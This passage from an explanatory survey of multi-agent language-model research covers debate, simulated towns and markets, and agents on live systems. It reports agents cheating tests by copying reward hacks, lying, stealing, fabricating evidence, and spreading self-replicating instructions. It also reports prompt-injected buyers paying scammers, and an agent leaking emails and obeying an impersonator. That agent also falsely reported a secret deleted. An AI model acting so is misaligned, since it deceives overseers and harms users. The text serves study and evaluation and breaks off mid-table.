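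Batra and colleagues continued the debate for twelve rounds on a subset of the questions. By the end, 94 to 99 percent of the groups that had disagreed at first were unanimous, compared with about 36 percent when the agents couldn't communicate. By the formula above, three debaters were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, while three agents that had worked alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10. The debaters' figure implies a correlation of at least 0.9, so a vote among them adds almost nothing.

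Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 10 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best current ones. When Choi and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model on school maths, the vote scored 94.3 percent and the best debate scored 94.0 percent. Some stronger models may benefit more from debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested models as judges, which read a debate between others and then decide. Debate significantly helped only GPT-5.2, and it lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models. One model is weak evidence of a trend, but it is a reason not to assume that the results for small models hold for all models.

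### When debate does help

Defenders of debate mostly accept that identical agents with identical information gain little from talking to each other. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that debate between copies of one model often fails to beat voting with the same compute, and that the clearer gains come from mixing different models or giving agents different information.

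A mixed group can gain because a strong agent corrects weaker ones. In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one model debate with a different model, the newcomer, and measured how much more the pair improved than when the third debater was another copy of the same model. The pair gained 9.58 points on average when the newcomer was better at the task, and only 0.49 when it was not. The gain was roughly proportional to the newcomer's lead in accuracy multiplied by uptake, which is how often a mistaken agent became correct after debating with a newcomer that was right. A rule fitted to nine such pairings predicted a gain of 15.1 points when Qwen-7B debated with the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, and the actual gain was 16.9.

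Holding a debate may have no advantage over asking the strongest model alone. In the five settings where Nilayam and colleagues could compare the two, the group's majority never did better than its strongest member at its best. The debates also used about 62 times as much text as a single call to that member.

Depending on one strong agent is also dangerous. Nilayam and colleagues grouped Qwen agents with a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B. After four rounds, the Qwen agents did 21.4 points better than a group of Qwens alone if the stronger model was honest. In an otherwise identical setup where it was told to defend a wrong answer, they did 6.2 points worse than the Qwens alone. Agents may also trust the wrong member for poor reasons. Batra and colleagues found that a claimed record of good answers swayed all three models they tested more than a claimed professorship did, and agents that can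 only talk can't check such a record.

Agents have more to tell one another when they have different information. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tested this on 375 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Three agents all received the same half of the documents about each question, and each also received its own part of the other half. They made forecasts, exchanged their reasons and forecast again. The group was right 77.9 percent of the time, 4 to 8 percentage points better than the strongest methods without divided evidence. Most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when all the agents had the same documents. In the warehouse, a dispatcher that had seen the hospital's earlier orders for 40 boxes could tell the others that 400 looked wrong.

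The goals agents are given may also matter. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, asked pairs of different models to find errors in another model's work. Debaters told to win made up evidence and overstated their case to the judge, while those told to agree dropped useful objections. Debaters told to add missing evidence and admit when the other was right did better than single agents at the same cost. But in this version a program also checked whether the debaters' quotations matched the source exactly, so some of the improvement may come from this small amount of outside feedback, which ordinary debates lack.

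### Instructions that spread through messages

Messages between agents can contain instructions. If an instruction includes a request to pass it on, and the agents follow it, the instruction can spread through the whole group, even if an attacker can reach only one member.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, measured how instructions spread between agents in a chain of short two-agent meetings. They erased the conversation after each meeting, so the agents kept only their files. The instructions ranged from displaying an advertisement to deleting a user's files, and they used an automated search to find wordings that spread well. A transmission counted as successful if the new agent carried out the action and saved the request to pass it on.

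The first agent, which the researchers set up as the carrier, passed on the instruction in 61 percent of meetings. Later agents did so in 55 percent if they had saved it in a file that their harness loads at the start of every session. At that rate, an instruction can keep spreading if each carrier meets about two new agents. Agents that had saved it in another file passed it on only 17 percent of the time, mostly because they never brought it up. So the spread relied heavily on lasting memory. In a conversation between agents without such memory, an instruction is gone once the operator deletes the transcript.

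Resistance varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to take part, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune, and messages alone failed to spread through a simulated social network. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited for now. But *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a 2026 paper, reports that attacks through shared documents reached 60 to 100 percent of the agents in groups of 30, depending on the model. Agents that work together can also learn to cheat from one another, though this is mainly a problem in simulated workplaces.

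### What a transcript can and cannot show

When a question has a known answer, an evaluator can compare accuracy before and after discussion, count how many answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and record how often the whole group is wrong together. An evaluator can measure much less when there is no known answer. Of Batra and colleagues' 2,400 questions, 700 had none, including some about moral dilemmas and public policy. On those, they could measure how far agents moved towards one another, but not whether the agents' positions improved. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) also studies how participants' positions change, which an evaluator can measure even if no answer is correct.

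It is also hard to tell why an agent changed its answer. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. With one model, 65.4 percent of the changes that followed a debate message had already happened by this point, compared with 22.3 percent of the changes that agents made while working alone. An overseer reading the transcript would see reasoning followed by a new answer, although the agent had often switched to that answer before writing the reasoning.

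### When someone acts on the conclusion

Suppose a program sends the warehouse's order to the supplier whenever all three agents agree that the quantity is correct. Each agent is right 70 percent of the time. If they answer separately and their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3 percent of the time and all three are wrong 2.7 percent of the time. They disagree the other 63 percent of the time, and the program then asks a person to look at the form.

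If the agents talk until they always agree, and each is still right 70 percent of the time, the program never asks anyone for help, and the agents agree on a wrong answer in 30 percent of cases instead of 2.7. The discussion has removed the disagreement that used to alert a person. The increase of 3.1 to 7.4 points in unanimous errors suggests that real debates are less extreme. Still, *From Debate to Decision* (2026) calls unanimous agreement on a wrong answer a systemic risk of debate. A manager, like the program, can mistakenly treat three agreeing agents as three separate checks.

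An agent that can only send messages can also lead agents with tools to take harmful actions. In another experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, six agents worked on a programming project. The one that carried the harmful instructions could only send messages, while the others had tools. In some trials with Gemini 3 Flash, agents that accepted the messages abandoned their work, rewrote shared files and changed settings so that the new goal would persist. The most serious actions were rare, and the agents caused no harm outside their isolated test environment. But an evaluator who had looked only at the messaging agent's own tools would have classed it as harmless.

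A sensible precaution for the warehouse is to record each agent's answer before the discussion starts and call a person if those answers differ. This won't help if all three misread the form in the same way, so the program should also compare the quantity with the hospital's earlier orders before sending anything to the supplier.

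## What goes wrong in simulated societies, games and markets?

Unlike a conversation, a simulated world can block some mistakes. The warehouse simulator, for example, rejects orders for more boxes than are in stock. But a simulated world also gives agents resources to use up, steal or fight over, and a record of one another's behaviour to copy.

### How a simulated world runs

A simulated world is a program that stores the world's state, shows each agent the part it may see, checks the agents' actions against the rules and works out the next state. For example, one round of Werewolf with seven agents has two werewolves who know each other, four villagers, and a seer who can learn one player's role each night. The werewolves try to kill the others, who try to vote the werewolves out.

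1. The program deals the roles and stores them, along with who is alive and whether it is day or night.
2. At night, it prompts the werewolves to choose a victim and the seer to choose a player to investigate. The villagers get no prompt.
3. It checks the answers. If a werewolf names a player who is already dead, the program rejects the choice and prompts the agent again.
4. It marks the victim as dead, gives the seer the role it asked about, and announces the death without revealing who was responsible.
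5. By day, the survivors speak in turn, and each message goes into the prompts of all the others.
6. Everyone votes. The program counts the votes, removes the player with the most and checks whether either side has won. If neither has, night falls again.

In the formal description, the stored roles are part of the state *s*, each prompt contains one agent's observation, the votes form a joint action, and the rule for counting them is part of the transition rule *P*.

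A simulated world enforces only the rules that its programmers wrote as code. In the game Werewolf, the program can block an illegal vote, but it can't stop players from lying. A werewolf that claims to be the seer breaks no rule, and it gains if the other players believe it.

Sometimes a language model runs the simulated world in place of a conventional program. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) mentions Concordia, a software library in which the "game master" is a language model. Such a world can respond to actions that nobody foresaw, but what the model writes then determines, for example, whether a dead player's vote counts.

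### Agents that remember

Unlike a game of Werewolf, several days of life in a simulated town produce a record too long to fit in an agent's prompt. Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) dealt with this problem in *Generative Agents*, which put 25 agents in a town called Smallville. They gave each agent three abilities that many later simulations have borrowed.

**Memory.** The harness saves everything the agent observes or does as a dated list of sentences. Before the agent acts, the harness scores each memory for recency, importance and relevance to the current situation, adds the three scores, and puts the memories with the highest totals in the prompt. For example, if each score runs from 0 to 1 and a neighbour asks about a party, this morning's breakfast might get 0.9 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.0. An invitation from last week might get 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the harness would put the invitation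 in the prompt.

During periodic **reflection**, the model draws general conclusions from recent memories, such as "my neighbour cares a lot about this party", and the harness saves them as new memories. Later reflections can build on earlier ones, so a wrong conclusion can influence an agent long after the events behind it have dropped out of the prompt.

**Planning.** The agent writes a rough plan for the day, breaks it into smaller steps and revises it when something unexpected happens.

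### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, used agents of this kind to study shared resources. In the best-known version of their simulation, GovSim, five agents fish in one lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, the program removes all the catches at once and publishes them, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double in number, up to the limit of 100. If *h* is the stock at the start of the month and *R* is the total catch, the next month's stock is

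h′ = min(100, 2(h − R)).

When fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses for good. The simulation lasts 12 months at most.

The five agents can each take 10 tons a month from a full lake, 50 in total, without reducing the next month's stock. If they take 12 each, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, and they empty the lake in the third month. Restraint benefits even a selfish agent that thinks ahead. Each agent gets 120 tons over the year if they all take 10 a month, but only 20 if they divide up the whole lake in the first month.

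Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three versions of the game: the lake, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute. Eight of the 13 models in their main results never kept the resource going for 12 months. GPT-4o did best, with 8 successes in 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4-turbo with 6.

Adding one line to the agents' memories, a warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, lengthened survival by four months on average. This suggests that the agents had trouble foreseeing the result of their combined catches. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which reuses GovSim to test a coordination method, leaves out the warning because it would supply reasoning that the method itself should produce.

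These models are old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the study and again found that large models could sustain the lake without the extra line, while small ones couldn't. When they mixed strong and weak models, the strong ones could lead the weak ones to behave more sustainably.

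Newer models still fail when the situation gets harder. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight of them in a version where each agent needs 7 units of fish per round to survive. The agents could also write laws as short programs, preview their effects and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, communities lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving in 52.5 percent of runs without laws and 75 percent of runs with them. This difference could be chance, since it was no longer significant after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could sustainably supply only 28 units a round to agents that together needed 35, communities lasted with nobody starving in 0 percent of runs without laws and 2.5 percent of runs with them.

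A community in that position can survive by removing a member early, and the agents often proposed this. But they passed only 1.6 percent of the removal laws whose preview named a victim. Rehm then took one law from the simulation and varied only its details. Agents approved the removal 8.3 percent of the time when the preview named the victim, and 54.7 percent of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview showed nobody. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had noticed it.

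Less drastic remedies also helped. Elected leaders lengthened survival by 128.6 percent in Faulkner and colleagues' version of GovSim. In Rehm's shrinking lake, a treasury of 100 units raised survival from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, mostly because the agents shared it out and removed nobody. Giving the models more time to reason raised survival by the same amount, but through more removals. But *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which reasoning models more often left it to others to contribute to the common good, and *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) concludes that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation.

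### Five towns with different models

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more kinds of choice than a fishing game does. They spent 15 days in a town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. Ten agents had fixed roles, such as explorer or conflict mediator. They needed energy to stay alive and credits to recharge it, and they could earn credits, give them away or steal them. If 70 percent of the agents voted for a proposal, they could change the town's constitution, add a tool or remove an agent.

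The program enforced some of the town's rules, so an agent could vote only at the town hall, whatever it wrote. Other rules existed only as text. The agents read that theft, violence and arson were crimes, but they had tools to commit all three.

Akkil and colleagues ran the same town with each of four models, then with a mixture of all four. In this table, crimes are punches, thefts and arson, and lies are those the researchers could confirm from the simulation's records.

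| Model in the town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Government | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | 58 proposals, 98 percent of votes in favour | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Rising throughout | Moderate activity | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | Many, until everyone was dead | A few proposals | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Few | No votes | 0 |
| Mixture | 3 of 10 | 237 | Most votes, near deadlock | 12 |

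The Claude town was the most stable, but its agents almost never voted against anything. Akkil and colleagues' scale treats approval above 85 percent as a sign of rubber-stamping. The town also had the most confirmed lies, which a count of crimes alone would have missed. Typically, an agent said that it had no credits and would soon shut down, and asked others for help, when the ledger showed that it still had credits.

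Some models committed crimes at different rates when they shared a town with other models. Grok agents committed crimes in 4.6 percent of their actions when they lived only with each other and in 0.4 percent in the mixed town. The rate for Gemini agents fell from 5.3 to 4.2 percent. The rate for Claude agents rose from zero to 0.04 percent, all from one agent, Kade. After a Gemini agent, Flora, had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions.

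Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. Kade's case fits this well, because Kade had committed no violations in the all-Claude town. The comparison for Grok is weaker, because the mixed town had only three Grok agents, in three of the ten roles, while the all-Grok town quickly descended into revenge attacks, which need several aggressive agents. An agent's model and the surrounding population also don't explain everything that happened in the mixed town, where Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes and the third Gemini agent committed three.

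### A market of buyers and sellers

Unlike *Emergence World*, where agents were free to ignore the economy, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulates only an economy. Each buying agent represents a customer who wants, for example, certain Mexican dishes from a restaurant with live music. Each selling agent represents a business and has access to its menu and prices. The agents can search, send and receive messages, propose orders and pay for them. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

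The score for a purchase is

U = V × F − P,

where *V* is what the order is worth to the customer, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Bansal and colleagues set *V* at twice the average price of the dishes. If the dishes cost $15 on average, an agent that gets them for $14 with live music scores 30 − 14 = 16. Without the music, it scores −14.

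When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible score. The agents did worse with an ordinary search, and longer lists of results lowered their scores further. Increasing the results from three to 100 lowered the total score by 4.3 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw.

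The buyers also strongly favoured whichever business made an offer first. Depending on the model and the type of business, they took the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time and the third almost never. GPT-4.1 was among the models less inclined to take the first offer, but in the market for building contractors it still did so 60 percent of the time and took the third 13.3 percent of the time. This does no harm when the offers are equally good, but if buyers never wait for a better one, a business gains more from answering quickly than from improving its food or lowering its prices.

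Some businesses tried to cheat the buyers with invented awards, fake reviews, or prompt injection (instructions hidden in a business's description). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models did not, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

The market was static, so agents could not learn from bad purchases and dishonest businesses could not lose their reputations. In a real market, repeated dealings might protect buyers, but they would also give sellers time to learn which tricks work.

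### Cheating that spreads

Reputation depends on what agents can see of one another's past behaviour, but agents can also learn to cheat from that record. Vaid (2026) showed this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Vaid registered each experiment's design and predictions before running it.

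Each agent got a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests, and told them to write "ABORT" and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly abort or submit the correct program, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

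Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file of everyone's submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected" depending on whether it passed the tests. In the first round, while the file was still empty, 33 percent of the agents in teams cheated. The increase seems to have been caused by a single sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions left it out.

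Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Results varied for other models. In a later experiment, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That result may not hold for other Anthropic models or tasks, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

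Many agents copied a cheat even after it had been caught. In one experiment, 96 percent of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68 percent still did so when they were told in an extra line that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated.

Cheating probably spreads for two reasons. The "accepted" label suggests that cheating is allowed, and the code shows how to do it. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission but leaves the code visible. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats from the file would stop the spread, though that seems an obvious thing to try.

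Warnings from honest agents worked better before the file said the cheat had been accepted. When the file didn't say whether it had been accepted, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. When the file said it had been accepted, 82 percent cheated despite the warning. In the warehouse, a dispatcher that noticed a colleague skipping safety checks would need to object before the system marked the delivery as a success.

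Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Copying may not explain all of this cheating, because agents that saw six honest teammates fail also cheated 14 percent of the time. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

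Whether the habit lasts therefore depends on the setting. In another experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, which they started with an empty file in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so we can't infer from them how often such a chain would start in a real company.

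### Which of these harms need other agents?

If a single agent would cause the same harm as a group, an evaluator can find it with a simpler test. For GovSim, Piatti and colleagues asked each model on its own how much to catch. No model chose a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time, and differences on this test accounted for 92 percent of the variation in how long the models' groups survived. Much of the depletion in GovSim therefore came from poor foresight, which a test of one agent would reveal.

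Some of the failures did depend on the group. An agent that works out the right catch still gains nothing from restraint if the others take everything. When Piatti and colleagues stopped agents running on the four most successful models from talking to each other, overuse of the resource rose by 22 percent. In another experiment, they added a selfish newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents that had spent three months together. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53 to 33 percent and the catches became much less equal, effects that tests of the original four agents alone could not have shown.

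The cheating in Vaid's experiments depends only partly on having a group. Most of the experiments used a prepared file in place of live teammates, so one agent and a forged record are enough to show that a model will copy a cheat. When the file presented the accepted cheat as a teammate's, 84 of 84 agents cheated, and 72 of 84 did so when it was presented as the agent's own earlier attempt. Cheating needs a group to spread, because one agent's cheat has to become the next agent's example. A tester who gives each agent a clean folder will miss both the copying and the spread.

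Two of the market's problems could be found by testing a single buyer. Giving it three prepared offers would reveal the preference for the first offer, and giving it one dishonest description would reveal the weakness to prompt injection. The pressure on businesses to compete on speed appears only when there are many buyers. Similarly, an agent in *Emergence World* could run out of energy through its own neglect, but a feud required two agents.

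Collusion is when two or more agents work together, secretly or openly, against someone else's interests. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which pairs of agents colluded, but their own market is a poor test of it because the selling agents' job is to answer customers. The Claude town came closer, because its agents coordinated two experiments in which they deliberately spread false claims to see how the others would react. Akkil and colleagues counted these 11 claims separately from the 18 lies, since the agents had openly declared the experiments and it is debatable whether such claims break a rule.

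### Objections to social simulations

**The games may already be in the models' training data.** Textbooks cover the overuse of shared resources, and GovSim's code is public. A newer model might recognise the lake scenario and repeat the answer of 10 tons each from memory. Faulkner and colleagues mention a similar worry about a simulation of US elections, because the models may have seen the real results in training.

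Familiarity with the problem should make cooperation easier, though, so it doesn't explain why so many models emptied the lake. It is a better reason to doubt later successes. Researchers can address that doubt by changing the story while keeping the arithmetic. The models did better with the lake than with the pasture or the river, although the three are mathematically the same, so at least some models weren't applying a memorised formula. Curvo and colleagues went further and replaced the fish with rubbish that housemates have to clear. Vaid's problems guard against memorisation differently, because a model that remembers the correct program will still fail the faulty test.

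**Small changes to the prompt can change the result.** In Rehm's study, agents voted on a law that would remove them from a community that could not feed everyone. When the prompt included an added sentence about duty to the community, 91 percent accepted their own removal, compared with 2.5 percent when the sentence was about self-interest. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) argues more generally that layers of prompts and built-in incentives make it hard to tell what keeps a group cooperating.

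This is a good argument against statements such as "this model is cooperative". The experiments are still useful, because every real agent also runs on a prompt that somebody wrote. The sentence that set off cheating in Vaid's teams was a true, ordinary description of how the system worked, and a company could easily include it in a prompt. A tester should therefore try several wordings and report how much the results vary.

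**Agents may be playing a part.** The prompts in *Emergence World* came close to encouraging misconduct. They told agents that asserting "social dominance" through punches and threats could gain them influence, but also that violence was a crime. The conflict mediator was told to "manufacture productive conflict", and the description of the arson tool reserved it for characters driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos". An agent that burned down a library may have been acting out the story it thought the prompt called for. These studies don't settle whether agents behave differently when they recognise that a world is simulated.

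For this reason, the fires are poor evidence that a model wants to destroy things or would do so as an office assistant. But the prompts can't explain the differences between towns, because all the models received the same ones. An agent in the risk researcher's role committed crimes in 3.6 percent of its actions when Grok ran it and 0.07 percent when Claude did. Intentions also matter less once an agent has real tools, because deleting a file in character does the same damage as deleting it for any other reason. Vaid's experiments largely avoid the problem of role-play, because the agents had no character to play and their instructions expressly forbade what they did.

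Even judging what an agent did can be difficult when the agent acted only through words. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to look for lies, and it flagged 28 statements in the mixed town. They could confirm only 12 as lies. Another seven were not lies, including true reports of thefts and fires, and the remaining nine were impossible to check.

**Most studies have very few runs.** Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times per version of the game, Curvo and colleagues repeated each original setup three times, and Bansal and colleagues ran each market five times. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses GovSim, also has five runs per condition. Akkil and colleagues report detailed figures for only one run of each town, although they say repeated runs ended in broadly the same way.

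A few runs can be enough to show a large difference. GPT-4o succeeded in 8 of 15 runs and the small Llama model in none, which is unlikely to be luck. But if the runs are independent, 8 out of 15 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 30 to 75 percent, so GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3 Opus, which succeeded 7 times, isn't good evidence that it is the better model. The exact crime rates in *Emergence World* are also uncertain, because one early fight can affect everything that follows. Vaid's experiments are much stronger on sample size, usually with 84 agents per condition, though the 84 came from six attempts at each of 14 problems rather than from 84 separate tasks.

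## What changes when agents work on live digital systems?

A simulated town contains only the agents and objects that its makers put there, and the makers can restart it after a bad run. A live digital system, such as a mailbox or a public forum, also serves people who have nothing to do with the experiment. In the cases described here, people connected the agents to such systems on purpose, though agents have sometimes reached them by accident during tests.

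Suppose the three warehouse agents now run the company's real ordering system. Anyone who knows the order agent's email address can write to it, and a stranger's message enters its prompt just as the hospital's does. The agent can spend the company's money, so a persuasive message can cost the company a lot. It keeps notes from one day to the next, so a false note can affect orders for weeks. Nobody can reset the supplier to undo a mistaken order. Some messages may come from other agents, whose instructions the warehouse can't see and whose owners it may not be able to identify. In the formal description, nobody has a complete list of the agents *N* or can write down the transition rule *P*.

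### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* reports what six agents did under these conditions. They ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat, email, files and scheduled tasks. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. The agents kept notes in files and could edit their own operating instructions. Twenty researchers communicated with them by chat and email over two weeks in early 2026.

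The agents did much of what strangers asked. One researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, mostly of messages unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the number and bank details included. A test that asked only for the number would have missed this leak.

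The agents also had trouble telling strangers from their owners. A researcher changed the name on a chat account to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash checked the account's permanent ID and refused to obey. In a new private channel, Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation and accepted the researcher as its owner. It then deleted its own memory and configuration files and handed over administrative access. After the two weeks, a researcher used the same disguise to report falsely that a man was planning violence, and Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list.

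Because the agents kept notes, an attacker could influence them long after a conversation ended. Ash agreed to write a "constitution" for its chat server with a researcher and saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time, and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one holiday, Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and sent the link to another agent without being asked. The attacker could rewrite these instructions after the agents had accepted them, whereas the instructions that Papadopoulos and colleagues tracked stayed much the same as they spread.

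In another case, a researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it erased its own email setup and told the researcher that the secret was gone. Its owner then found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's server. The owner also had to reinstall the email software.

Having several agents sometimes made things worse. A researcher told Ash and another agent to keep replying to each other, and they did so for at least nine days. When the two Claude agents received an email claiming that someone had stolen their owner's accounts, they immediately and correctly dismissed it as a trick. But when challenged, they checked by asking the owner's chat account for confirmation, which a thief in control of the account would also have given. Each agent treated the other's agreement as further support.

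But agents also protected one another. One of the Claude agents noticed that a researcher had asked them both to move a file, warned the other that this looked like manipulation, and persuaded it to stop complying. In other trials, agents refused to forge an email, to change a bank account number in stored messages, or to spread instructions hidden in coded text.

The researchers were looking for weaknesses, so we can't use their results to estimate how often agents fail. They didn't record every unsuccessful attempt, and several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. People also prompted most of the agents' actions, partly because scheduled tasks often didn't run, so we learn little about what such agents do when left alone. The Kimi and Claude agents had different owners and faced different attacks, so we can't fairly compare the two models from their records.

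Some of the weaknesses are simple to fix. For example, an owner could put a permanent account ID in the agent's instructions, which should stop the disguise from working on that chat service. *Agents of Chaos* argues that a deeper problem would remain, because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text and can't reliably tell them apart. The refusals suggest that models can still often recognise a suspicious request, but a stranger on a live system can keep trying and may need to succeed only once.

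### What passes between agents on Moltbook

The researchers knew who owned the six agents, whereas Moltbook, a forum launched in late January 2026, is open to any agent. Agents post, comment and vote there much as people do on Reddit, and people are only supposed to watch. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports more than 2.8 million registered agents. Many of them also work as assistants or programmers, so what an agent reads on the forum could affect what it does elsewhere.

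Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that 18.4 percent of 39,026 posts contained language that might prompt other agents to act. Their method flags any post containing a word or phrase from a list that includes "use", "should" and "how to", so a post recommending a novel could count as much as one telling other agents to run a harmful program. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, cites a narrower finding by the Simula Research Laboratory, that 2.6 percent of content contained prompt injections. Neither figure shows whether any agent obeyed, and Manik and Wang could not see what agents did after reading a post.

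Posts with such language drew a larger share of warnings (for example, that something was unsafe or against the rules) than other posts did. Manik and Wang interpret this as a sign that agents were enforcing norms without human moderators. That is possible, but developers train models to warn people about risky advice, so each agent might have given the same warning without meeting another agent. If agents warned more often after reading others' warnings, that would be better evidence that a norm had passed between them.

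The evidence on stereotypes has a similar gap. In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) searched 1.08 million posts for general claims about humans and used GPT-5.1 to classify them. They found 5,248 claims that judged humans' competence, autonomy, friendliness or morality. Of these 5,248 claims, 68.5 percent were about competence and about 73 percent were negative, often describing humans as slow or unreliable. They worry that agents may come to treat human judgement as a weak check on their work.

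However, the share of negative claims, apparently counted over a wider set of statements, stayed between 40 and 46 percent across ten-day periods. We might expect that share to rise if agents were learning contempt for humans from one another. A steady share fits better with models repeating ideas from their training or prompts, though a constant flow of new agents could hide changes in existing ones. Estimates of outright hostility also vary. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes a study by Riegler and Gautam that found widespread anti-human sentiment, while Li found anti-human manifestos in at most 0.43 percent of posts.

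Agents on Moltbook may have had few chances to change one another's minds in conversation. Li found that 93.8 percent of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other commented back only about 1 percent of the time. Agents could still have been influenced by posts they read but didn't reply to.

### How much of it did agents write?

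Moltbook's poor security casts doubt on Manik and Wang's assumption that agents wrote everything on the forum. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, found 1.5 million agents in the forum's database but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The forum had no way to check whether an "agent" was a program or a person. Until its staff fixed a database fault at the start of February, anyone could also take over an account or rewrite a post. Wiz confirmed this by editing a post. So even a post under a real agent's name might not be what that agent wrote.

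Li tried to separate agents from people by their timing. OpenClaw agents wake up on a schedule, usually every four hours or more on Moltbook, while people prompt them at irregular moments. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an account's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap.

For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours average 4 hours and have a CoV of about 0.16. Gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours also average 4 hours, but their CoV is 1.5. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people, and left out accounts with fewer than five posts. These are the results for the forum's first two weeks:

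| Timing of posts | Accounts | Share of classified accounts | Share of all accounts that posted or commented |
|---|---|---|---|
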